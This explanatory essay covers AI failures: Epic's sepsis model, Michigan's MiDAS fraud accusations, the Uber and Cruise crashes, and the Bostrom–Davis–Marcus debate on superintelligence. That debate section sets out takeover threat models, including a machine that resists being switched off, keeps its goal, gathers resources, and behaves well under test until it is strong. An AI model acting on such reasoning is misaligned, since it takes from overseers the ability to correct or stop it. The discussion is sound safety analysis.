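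The team never used the neural network on patients, so it harmed nobody. The team could have removed the asthma pattern, for example by retraining the network without asthma as an input, but nobody could read the network to find out what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also done well because they received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but stored it as a single weight that a person could change.

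In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a more accurate type of readable model:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so in this case making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The asthma pattern was still there, and the model also scored patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, perhaps for the same reason. Doctors have to notice that a pattern is odd before they can correct it, and they could easily miss less surprising errors. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants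 to know what usually happens under usual care, but is dangerous for deciding treatment.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are ambiguous. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is in more than half of American hospitals, released a model meant to warn staff early. Every 15 minutes it calculated a risk score from each patient's record, and a high enough score could trigger an alert. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

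To train its sepsis model, Epic's engineers had to specify which past patients had sepsis and when it began. They identified the patients from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or tests. As Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have an infection, but the doctor who prescribed them already suspects one. The training target left out the unstated requirement that an early warning should tell doctors something they don't yet know.

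*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), from Singh's group, checked the scores at Michigan's own hospital against a stricter definition of sepsis and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. The AUC fell to 0.63. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught 33% of the cases, while flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18%. About 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could most have helped.

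Singh conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. But a definition that dates sepsis from when the doctor acts is of little use for an early warning. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later test in which researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, and the model did no better than chance.

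Nobody has counted the patients who suffered because the model missed their sepsis or because staff stopped paying attention to alerts. The burden on staff is easier to document. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patients arrived, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model's failures came mainly from a bad choice of training target and poor testing. Hospitals commonly installed such tools without checking them on their own patients.

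Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. Measured against the earliest sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours.

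The improvement is real, but the study probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. It counts patients as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so patients with untreated sepsis count as healthy. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives, and few studies of any sepsis tool have done so. In 2022 one of the group, Yasir Tarabichi, reported a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department in which patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw sepsis alerts. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found better survival after San Diego hospitals introduced COMPOSER, a tool based on neural networks, but they compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could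 explain part of the gain. Arabi and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger randomised trial in Saudi Arabia and found fewer deaths on wards with electronic alerts. Those alerts used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, not machine learning. Sepsis alerts can apparently help patients, but none of these studies tested whether a learned model helps them more than a simple rule.

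### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost $47 million. It was supposed to process claims efficiently and detect fraud. MiDAS ran on rules that people had written and did not learn from examples.

Claimants' lawyers later described in court how the software worked. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent claimants an online questionnaire if the reports disagreed. It could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. It also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If a worker earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the software would assign 500 dollars to every week, so the worker's truthful reports of no earnings in the other eight weeks would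 look false. The state's own review, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), acknowledges that some accusations rested on quarterly wages that people had not earned in the weeks they claimed. The rules did not account for something almost any adult knows, that people who lose their jobs stop earning, and no official looked at the cases before the accusations went out.

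Bad data made things worse. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's version of a Detroit Free Press article, describes agency records and judges' decisions that the newspaper obtained. Some information from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe did not reach MiDAS intact, and the software could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into another system. MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job.

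Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency relied on such findings without human review, and it has admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that time. Michigan charged penalties of four times the amount in dispute, the highest in the country, and collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds. Some people faced criminal charges. Brian Russell had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

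Administrative judges hearing appeals were blaming MiDAS for false findings by April 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped issuing findings automatically. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April 2016 the state auditor criticised the agency for not properly telling people why it had accused them. That December, a review of some of the cases found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

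The fuller review in 2017 gave a lower figure. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had flagged and an investigator had then examined, for a total of about 44,000 reversals. The investigators may have deferred to the computer, though they may also have had the harder cases. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures false accusations of fraud, and some of those people may still have owed repayments.

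MiDAS lacked everyday knowledge about jobs, as most rule-based systems would, but the agency's managers were most responsible for the disaster. They removed the people who could have supplied that knowledge and kept going after judges had pointed out the errors. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people whose constitutional rights the state had violated to seek money damages, and the state later settled the case for $20 million. MiDAS stayed in use with human checks. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency gave the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it. In December 2023 the agency was still describing the replacement as a future step.

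### The assumption that the systems work

Russell's bankruptcy opens the article by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which argues that people who debate AI policy too readily assume that the products work. The group went through a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four classes:

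- Impossible tasks are ones that no software could do. The group's examples include detecting criminality from a person's face, and predicting crime without accurate records of where crimes happen.
- Engineering failures come from bad design, careless construction or missing safeguards. Idaho built a formula to limit disabled people's Medicaid support after throwing out two-thirds of its records as faulty. Another example is Uber's test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which had no alert for an inattentive driver.
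- Post-deployment failures appear when a product meets conditions that its makers did not plan for. Google's search engine once answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.
- Communication failures are false or exaggerated claims. The start-up ScaleFactor sold accounting software that supposedly used AI, while human accountants did most of the work.

Raji and colleagues classify Epic's model as an engineering failure, because it was tested too little, and Watson for Oncology as both an impossible task and a communication failure. They also write that Epic's model discriminated against under-represented groups. The published summary of the 2021 evaluation contains no such finding, and the 2026 study of the second version found no major differences in accuracy by race, sex or age beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

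The group sorted cases by the stage at which people's work went wrong, so missing common sense is not one of the classes. The asthma rule would probably count as a design failure, because the team trained on the wrong outcome, and the seizure answer counts as a post-deployment failure. In both cases the software also lacked knowledge that any adult has. The database cannot show how often AI products fail, because the group selected only failures and journalists rarely report on a system that works.

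Their evidence that people make this assumption comes from policy documents and research. One survey they cite covered a large number of ethics guidelines and found just one that explicitly asked that AI meet the public's expectations. Researchers who study fairness often look for a compromise between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the product is accurate. An auditor could confirm that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates without checking whether it picks good employees. The group argues that existing law already offers remedies. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

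They extend the argument to the fear that people will lose control of a superintelligent machine, which they call extremely premature. They reason that AI must work at all before it can be dangerous because it works too well. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a vendor's claims at face value. It is a weaker reply to people who worry about future systems, since those people can accept that MiDAS and Watson for Oncology failed and still expect later machines to succeed.

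## 2014 to 2019: The argument that overreach is a greater danger than superintelligence

Fear of superintelligent machines reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had applauded the book. Several AI researchers answered that the machines they worked with were too limited for superintelligence to be the most pressing danger, and that people already trusted those machines with too much. Marcus and Davis argued this at greatest length in *Rebooting AI*.

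### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's case has seven steps:

1. Sooner or later, some line of research will probably produce intelligence well beyond the human level. AI is the likeliest route, ahead of genetic selection or links between brains and computers.
2. A machine that is good at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at making the next improvement. It might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in years, or possibly in hours.
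3. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
4. Most goals give a machine reason to seek the same intermediate things. It will achieve more of whatever it aims at if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and gathers resources.
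5. The first machine to pull far enough ahead could become too powerful for anyone to stop.
6. Programmers would struggle to write down a goal that covers everything people care about. Tests might not expose a mistake, because a weak machine with a bad goal would have reason to behave well until it was strong.
7. A superintelligence could therefore destroy humanity without any malice, as a side effect of pursuing a badly chosen goal.

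Bostrom expresses the second step as an equation,

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. If R stays constant and the machine does nearly all the work on itself, O grows in proportion to I, and I grows exponentially. One of his example curves even reaches infinity after 18 months, though he adds that physical limits would intervene sooner.

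Nick Bostrom's most famous illustration dates from 2003, according to Quanta Magazine. People give a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the whole world into them because nothing else counts towards its goal. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not help, because the machine can never be completely certain that it counted correctly and keeps using up resources to check. In a video, Gary Marcus tells a version in which the machine runs out of metal and starts extracting the small amount in people. He thinks people who worry about this are "scared about the wrong things".

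### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's book within months of its publication. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he praises its survey of the routes to superhuman intelligence but thinks its argument about danger rests on assumptions that Bostrom has not justified. One is that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that works across animals, let alone machines, and the writer Kevin Kelly also rejects the idea that intelligence has a single dimension. Davis also doubts that making a human-level machine faster would make it superintelligent. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, given ten times as long.

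Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he points out that Bostrom had called the single dimension a simplification. The argument also works with many separate abilities, provided that a machine's skill at programming lets it improve both that skill and others. Bostrom worries about speed precisely because it saves time. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Bensinger concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the machine has to wait for the accelerator. His case is stronger than Davis's, but this concession matters because much of science and nearly all of industry involves waiting for physical processes.

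Davis also doubted that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. He pointed out that elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not rule over them, and later added that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius sent to them from 2019. Bensinger had imagined a person who went back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and who might well come to dominate. The main difference is that Bensinger's traveller brings technology. A machine's equivalent is whatever people have connected it to, such as bank accounts, factories and other computers, so the dispute about power depends partly on how much access people give it.

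Davis thought it easy to keep control of a machine that people themselves build. Engineers could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, disagreed. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he writes that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Alan Turing had raised the same possibility without much faith in it. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of the switch too, and he compares relying on it to planning to beat a champion Go program by simply playing the right moves.

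Russell's answer assumes that the machine can act on the switch, which Davis's sealed device should prevent. But Davis has since named two exceptions. A malicious builder could leave the switch out, and a machine that runs the power grid may be too disruptive to turn off even though the switch works. The second exception doesn't require superintelligence, because people who come to depend on a system lose the practical ability to stop it, however limited it is. In his review, Davis had recommended controlling power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand very well. He also had no objection to rules that would halt research far short of human-level intelligence.

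### Too stupid, or too far away

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that people worry computers will get too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over. Michigan's fraud system is a good example of this kind of overreach. Computers that are too stupid now could still become too smart later, though, so the example doesn't show that the fear of superintelligence is mistaken.

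Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, argued that it was too early to worry about superintelligence. In 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what it would breathe on arrival. Which comparison fits better depends on whether anyone is trying to build general intelligence. Ng could reasonably say in 2015 that hardly anyone knew how to begin, but some laboratories, such as Google's DeepMind, had already stated that this was their aim.

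In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked fellows of the field's main American association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never, which he reported as evidence that experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *MIT Technology Review* that someone could answer "more than 25 years" and still be seriously concerned, and that the worry had never depended on superintelligence being close. They were right about the survey, which had not asked how dangerous superintelligence would be.

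In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview by Robert Long for the research group AI Impacts, Davis puts the chance that autonomous AI will be one of humanity's major problems within the next two hundred years at "less than one in a hundred". He considers it fairly likely that people will cause serious harm by using AI destructively. His more urgent concerns are cybercrime, insecure household devices, fake news, autonomous weapons and an attacker who takes over every car connected to the internet. He says machines will also do the wrong thing through inadvertence and bad design, and that the remedy is the usual engineering practice of designing for failure.

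The estimate combines two judgements:

P(major problem) = P(such AI arrives) × P(major problem, if it arrives).

Davis says he would be surprised if AI reached human ability across the board within 50 years, but he gives no figure for 200 years. If he thinks there is an even chance of it by then, the second probability must be under 2% to fit his total. His confidence therefore seems to come mostly from believing that such machines would be easy to make safe, and only partly from believing that they are far off.

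He also named evidence that would change his mind. Startling progress on understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it, would bring his dates forward and make the safety problem harder. A tendency in some AI systems to pursue purposes of their own would also count, though he thought that wildly unlikely. Language models have since passed at least the story test, so by his own standard the 2019 estimate is due for revision.

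### The three gaps

In *Rebooting AI* Marcus and Davis explain why people expect too much of machines. Penguin Random House, the book's publisher, sums up the background: AI had succeeded in closed systems with fixed rules, while the real world is complex and open-ended. Marcus and Davis describe three errors that hide the difference:

- The gullibility gap is the tendency to credit machines with understanding. People have little practice at telling a thinking being from a program that gives a good imitation, so they treat fluent behaviour as a sign of thought, as ELIZA's users did.
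- The illusory progress gap is the mistake of treating progress on an easy problem as progress on a hard one. Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* looked like a step towards a machine that reads and reasons. But almost 95% of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so winning was often a matter of finding the right article.
- The robustness gap is the assumption that a system which works some of the time needs only a few adjustments to work all of the time.

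*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), the book's fourth chapter, demonstrates poor robustness in Google's Talk to Books, which turned the sentences of 100,000 books into lists of numbers and returned the twenty sentences whose numbers best matched a question. Marcus and Davis asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the twenty answers named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did, though a reader who knows the story would understand all three questions the same way.

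These errors lead to the book's theme, the fear that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp." Marcus and Davis write that this, rather than murderous machines, is their biggest fear. They see the real risk in narrow systems that have great power but no values or common sense to restrain them, such as weapons that choose their own targets and news feeds that chase short-term sales. PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, an anonymous summary from 2026, places the passage at the end of the chapter on trust.

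### The remedy

Most researchers in 2019 were trying to fix errors with more data and more computing power, according to a review of the book, TechTalks' *Rebooting AI* (2019). Marcus and Davis thought this would fail for a structural reason. The meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they fit together, a property that linguists call compositionality, and they saw no direct way for a neural network to handle it. Their simplest case is the word "not". Someone who asks for a fast food restaurant that is not McDonald's wants the program to build a list F of nearby fast food restaurants and a list M of McDonald's branches, and return

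F − M,

everything in F that is not in M. Ordinary software does this easily. A network trained on which words occur together has little to go on, because hardly anyone describes a Wendy's as "not McDonald's".

Marcus and Davis proposed combining the learning ability of neural networks with the explicit facts and rules of older AI. Developers would first build systems that can represent time, space, cause and effect, physical objects and people. They would then add ways of reasoning with uncertain and incomplete knowledge, and connect the whole to vision, movement and language. Once these were in place, the machine would start learning as a child does, adding what it reads and experiences to what it already has. McLaughlin (2019) notes in a review that a machine with these concepts should be able to follow general instructions, such as not to injure a human being. Marcus and Davis also wanted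 developers to adopt other engineers' habits, including thorough testing, backups and formal checks that software does what it should.

Marcus and Davis did not explain how to build most of what they proposed, as PrometheusRoot fairly complains, and the forty years of work on Cyc suggest how long the first stage alone might take. The reviewer Nicholas Meverel objects, following Dreyfus, that people do not perceive the world through a model made of explicit facts. On this view, a robot maid told to pick up a mess would need to know what a well-ordered room is, and therefore every purpose for which people might use the room. Marcus and Davis could answer that a robot doesn't have to grasp every purpose to be useful. In any case, their demands for testing and backups don't depend on the rest of the plan.

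### What machines could not do in 2019

The book is full of tasks that defeated the software of the time. The main ones, with results from the chapter on reading unless otherwise stated, are these:

- **Following a simple story.** In Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*, a boy called Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, meaning a wallet, and Mr. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket. To explain the slap, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in pockets, can lose them without noticing and can feel for them through cloth. In November 2018 a leading model answered two of four easy questions about the story correctly, and named Mr. Thompson as the person who found the wallet.
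- **Combining a fact with general knowledge.** Asked whether the singer Ella Fitzgerald was alive in 1960, the question-answering site WolframAlpha replied "No", because she was dead at the time of the question.
- **Handling "not".** Siri answered the request for a restaurant other than McDonald's with three branches of McDonald's.
- **Choosing the sense of a word.** Google Translate turned the French for "I eat an avocado for lunch" into "I eat a lawyer for lunch", since *avocat* means both and the training text mentioned lawyers more often.
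- **Putting together information from several places.** No assistant could compare how two newspapers covered the president.
- **Reading professional documents.** Marcus and Davis thought contracts, scientific papers and doctors' notes were beyond machines. A patient who says that mowing the lawn felt like an elephant sitting on him is reporting chest pain, which a program might file under elephants.
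- **Working in an ordinary home.** By Meverel's account of the book, a robot has to work out where it is, what is happening around it, what to do now, how to do it, and what to do later to reach its goals.

Language models have made most of the claims about reading out of date. PrometheusRoot reports that a current model handles a version of the "not McDonald's" request, and today's chatbots can answer questions about Almanzo, translate *avocat* from context and compare two articles. Marcus and Davis were wrong about the method as well as the timing of this progress. They wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not solve the problem of reading, but deep learning on far more text produced these gains.

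They were closer to the truth about robustness. While they were writing, Google Translate kept translating "works", in a sentence about an electrician who "works on Sundays", with the French verb for a machine that functions. By March 2019 it got the sentence right, but it made the old error again if they left off the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer". Models in 2026 handle such small changes correctly far more often, though their answers to the car-wash question were still far from consistent. In slides from 2023, Marcus still listed reasoning, compositionality and factual accuracy among the weaknesses of current AI. Machines can now summarise a contract or a doctor's note, but it is less clear that anyone should act on the summary without checking it. The claim about homes has held up best, since machines still largely can't do general housework without supervision.

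### Would a machine know better?

Marcus and Davis also argued directly against the paperclip story. getAbstract quotes them asking whether anyone could build an AI that understood the world well enough to turn the whole universe into paperclips but would still "remain utterly clueless about human values". Davis told AI Impacts that a machine with anything like human intelligence would need a lot of common sense, and that once it had this it would realise there was no point in turning the world into paperclips. He said the same of Russell's scenario in which a robot commits mass murder to fetch the milk.

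The argument is that a machine powerful enough to overcome the resistance of every government would know what people want and would act accordingly. The claim about knowledge is plausible, because the machine would have to predict what people want and how they would react, so it would surely know that they do not want to become paperclips. But it may not care what they want. A confidence trickster understands his victims' wishes and uses that understanding against them.

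Bostrom addressed this point in 2014. He imagines a machine that is programmed to make people happy and decides to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It may well understand that its programmers didn't intend this, but its goal is what they wrote, not what they meant. Bensinger gave Davis the same answer, adding that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

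In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell replies to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set for it, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell agrees that the machine might understand, but if its goal leaves out something people value, damage to that thing does not count as a problem by the machine's measure. Dafoe and Russell had likewise argued that the danger comes from a very capable system pursuing a badly specified objective, not from a malicious one. The paperclip story survives these objections because its machine can understand human values and still be indifferent to them.

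Davis had a better argument in his 2014 review. He asked why it should be technically difficult to make a machine that understood morality follow it, though he didn't claim that it would do so automatically. He suggested choosing a number of admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn their views from biographies, and it could not manipulate the views of the dead. He meant this only as a minimum standard, enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving people. He preferred it to Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might work out a better morality than the present one, because such a machine might conclude that humanity should no longer exist. Davis would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that decided for itself what was moral.

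Bensinger found the idea of using dead people's judgment interesting but saw a problem with when to install the rule. If programmers install it before the machine understands people, they have to define "admirable" and "disapprove" in code themselves. If they wait until it does, they must rely on a machine that may already have other goals to report honestly what the rule requires. They may not notice if its answer is wrong, because learning the wrong morality, unlike seeing badly, need not make a machine less capable.

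Language models have removed much of the first difficulty. They learned from ordinary text what people tend to disapprove of, and a developer can write Davis's rule in plain English. Davis was closer to right on this point than his critics. The second difficulty remains, because a model that can state a rule correctly may still break it. Some models did something similar in the experiments with impossible requests, though those were harmless slips, not signs of a rival goal.

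Even if Marcus and Davis were wrong about the paperclip argument, their priorities could still have been right in 2019, when Watson for Oncology and Epic's first sepsis model were real products and superintelligence was not. Whether overreach remained the greater danger after that year depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. If the worst case were the death of all eight billion people, even a 1% chance of it would amount to 80 million expected deaths. Davis's figure was an upper limit on the chance of a major problem, not of extinction, and he thought the safety research of the time was aimed at the wrong target.

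## 2009 to 2026: Driverless cars from promise to service

Cars driven by software are the kind of AI that Marcus and Davis feared, narrow systems with the power to kill. They are also unusually well documented. Public agencies investigate the worst crashes and publish what the software did, and Waymo now has enough driverless miles to be compared with human drivers.

### The promises

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years. In 2017 the project, by then a separate company called Waymo, was giving rides to several hundred volunteers around Phoenix, Arizona, usually with an employee at the wheel. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

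Other predictions were further off. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said the company would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. No such service existed in 2021, and a year later Ford closed Argo AI, the start-up it had been funding to build the software. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Tesla launched its first paid robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

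By early 2023 Waymo's cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company counted two collisions in that distance of the kind that drivers report to the police (Waymo, 2023). Its service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Bar-Hillel's "80% fallacy" describes the forecasts well. Cars could handle ordinary traffic fairly early, but developers spent most of the following decade on rare situations. Musk also forecast a car that could drive almost anywhere, while the service that arrived keeps to areas the company has mapped in advance.

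### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

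| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and driving along the left lane |
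| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second hold on emergency braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her in good time, from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Whenever it changed the object's label, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared. A person unsure whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a shopping cart would still know that it was the same shape as a second ago and that it was moving across the road.

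The labels also determined what the software expected an object to do. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, which was wrong for someone crossing it. It could give a pedestrian near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but it gave pedestrians elsewhere no goal. The software could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough, but it never did. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

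Uber's staff knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their closed-course training included motorised dummies that moved into the road. The median in Tempe had a brick pattern that looked like a path, though there were signs beside it directing people to the crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and the agency concluded that the division had not adequately managed the risks posed by its software's limitations.

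Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried about false alarms, in which a car brakes violently for a hazard that isn't there. Whenever the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, which most drivers would do by reflex.

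Some rough arithmetic shows how much the late prediction cost. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, that braked this hard at once would stop in

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

The software also had to build up its braking gradually, which adds about 13 metres and brings the stopping distance to about 42 metres. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped if the software had predicted then that she would keep crossing. The car was only about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

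The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars interfered and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but those speeds are far below the actual 39 mph.

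That left the operator to prevent the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. In tests under the same lighting, an officer could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

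The investigators also described how Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had done it 73 times. Psychologists had known for decades that people watch a machine badly when it seldom fails. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer delayed braking. It sold its self-driving division in 2020.

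### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in 2021 and charging them in 2022. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before 2 October 2023, when one ran over a woman and then dragged her.

Cruise (2024) published a report on a crash in which one of its driverless cars hit a woman. Cruise and GM had commissioned the report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical analysis. The woman had walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's software had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the woman but had not considered that they might collide.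 The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car then started to pull over to the outermost lane, which a human driver would probably not have done. Its software determined where the impact had occurred from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was lying face down, too low for the lidar to detect anything but one raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

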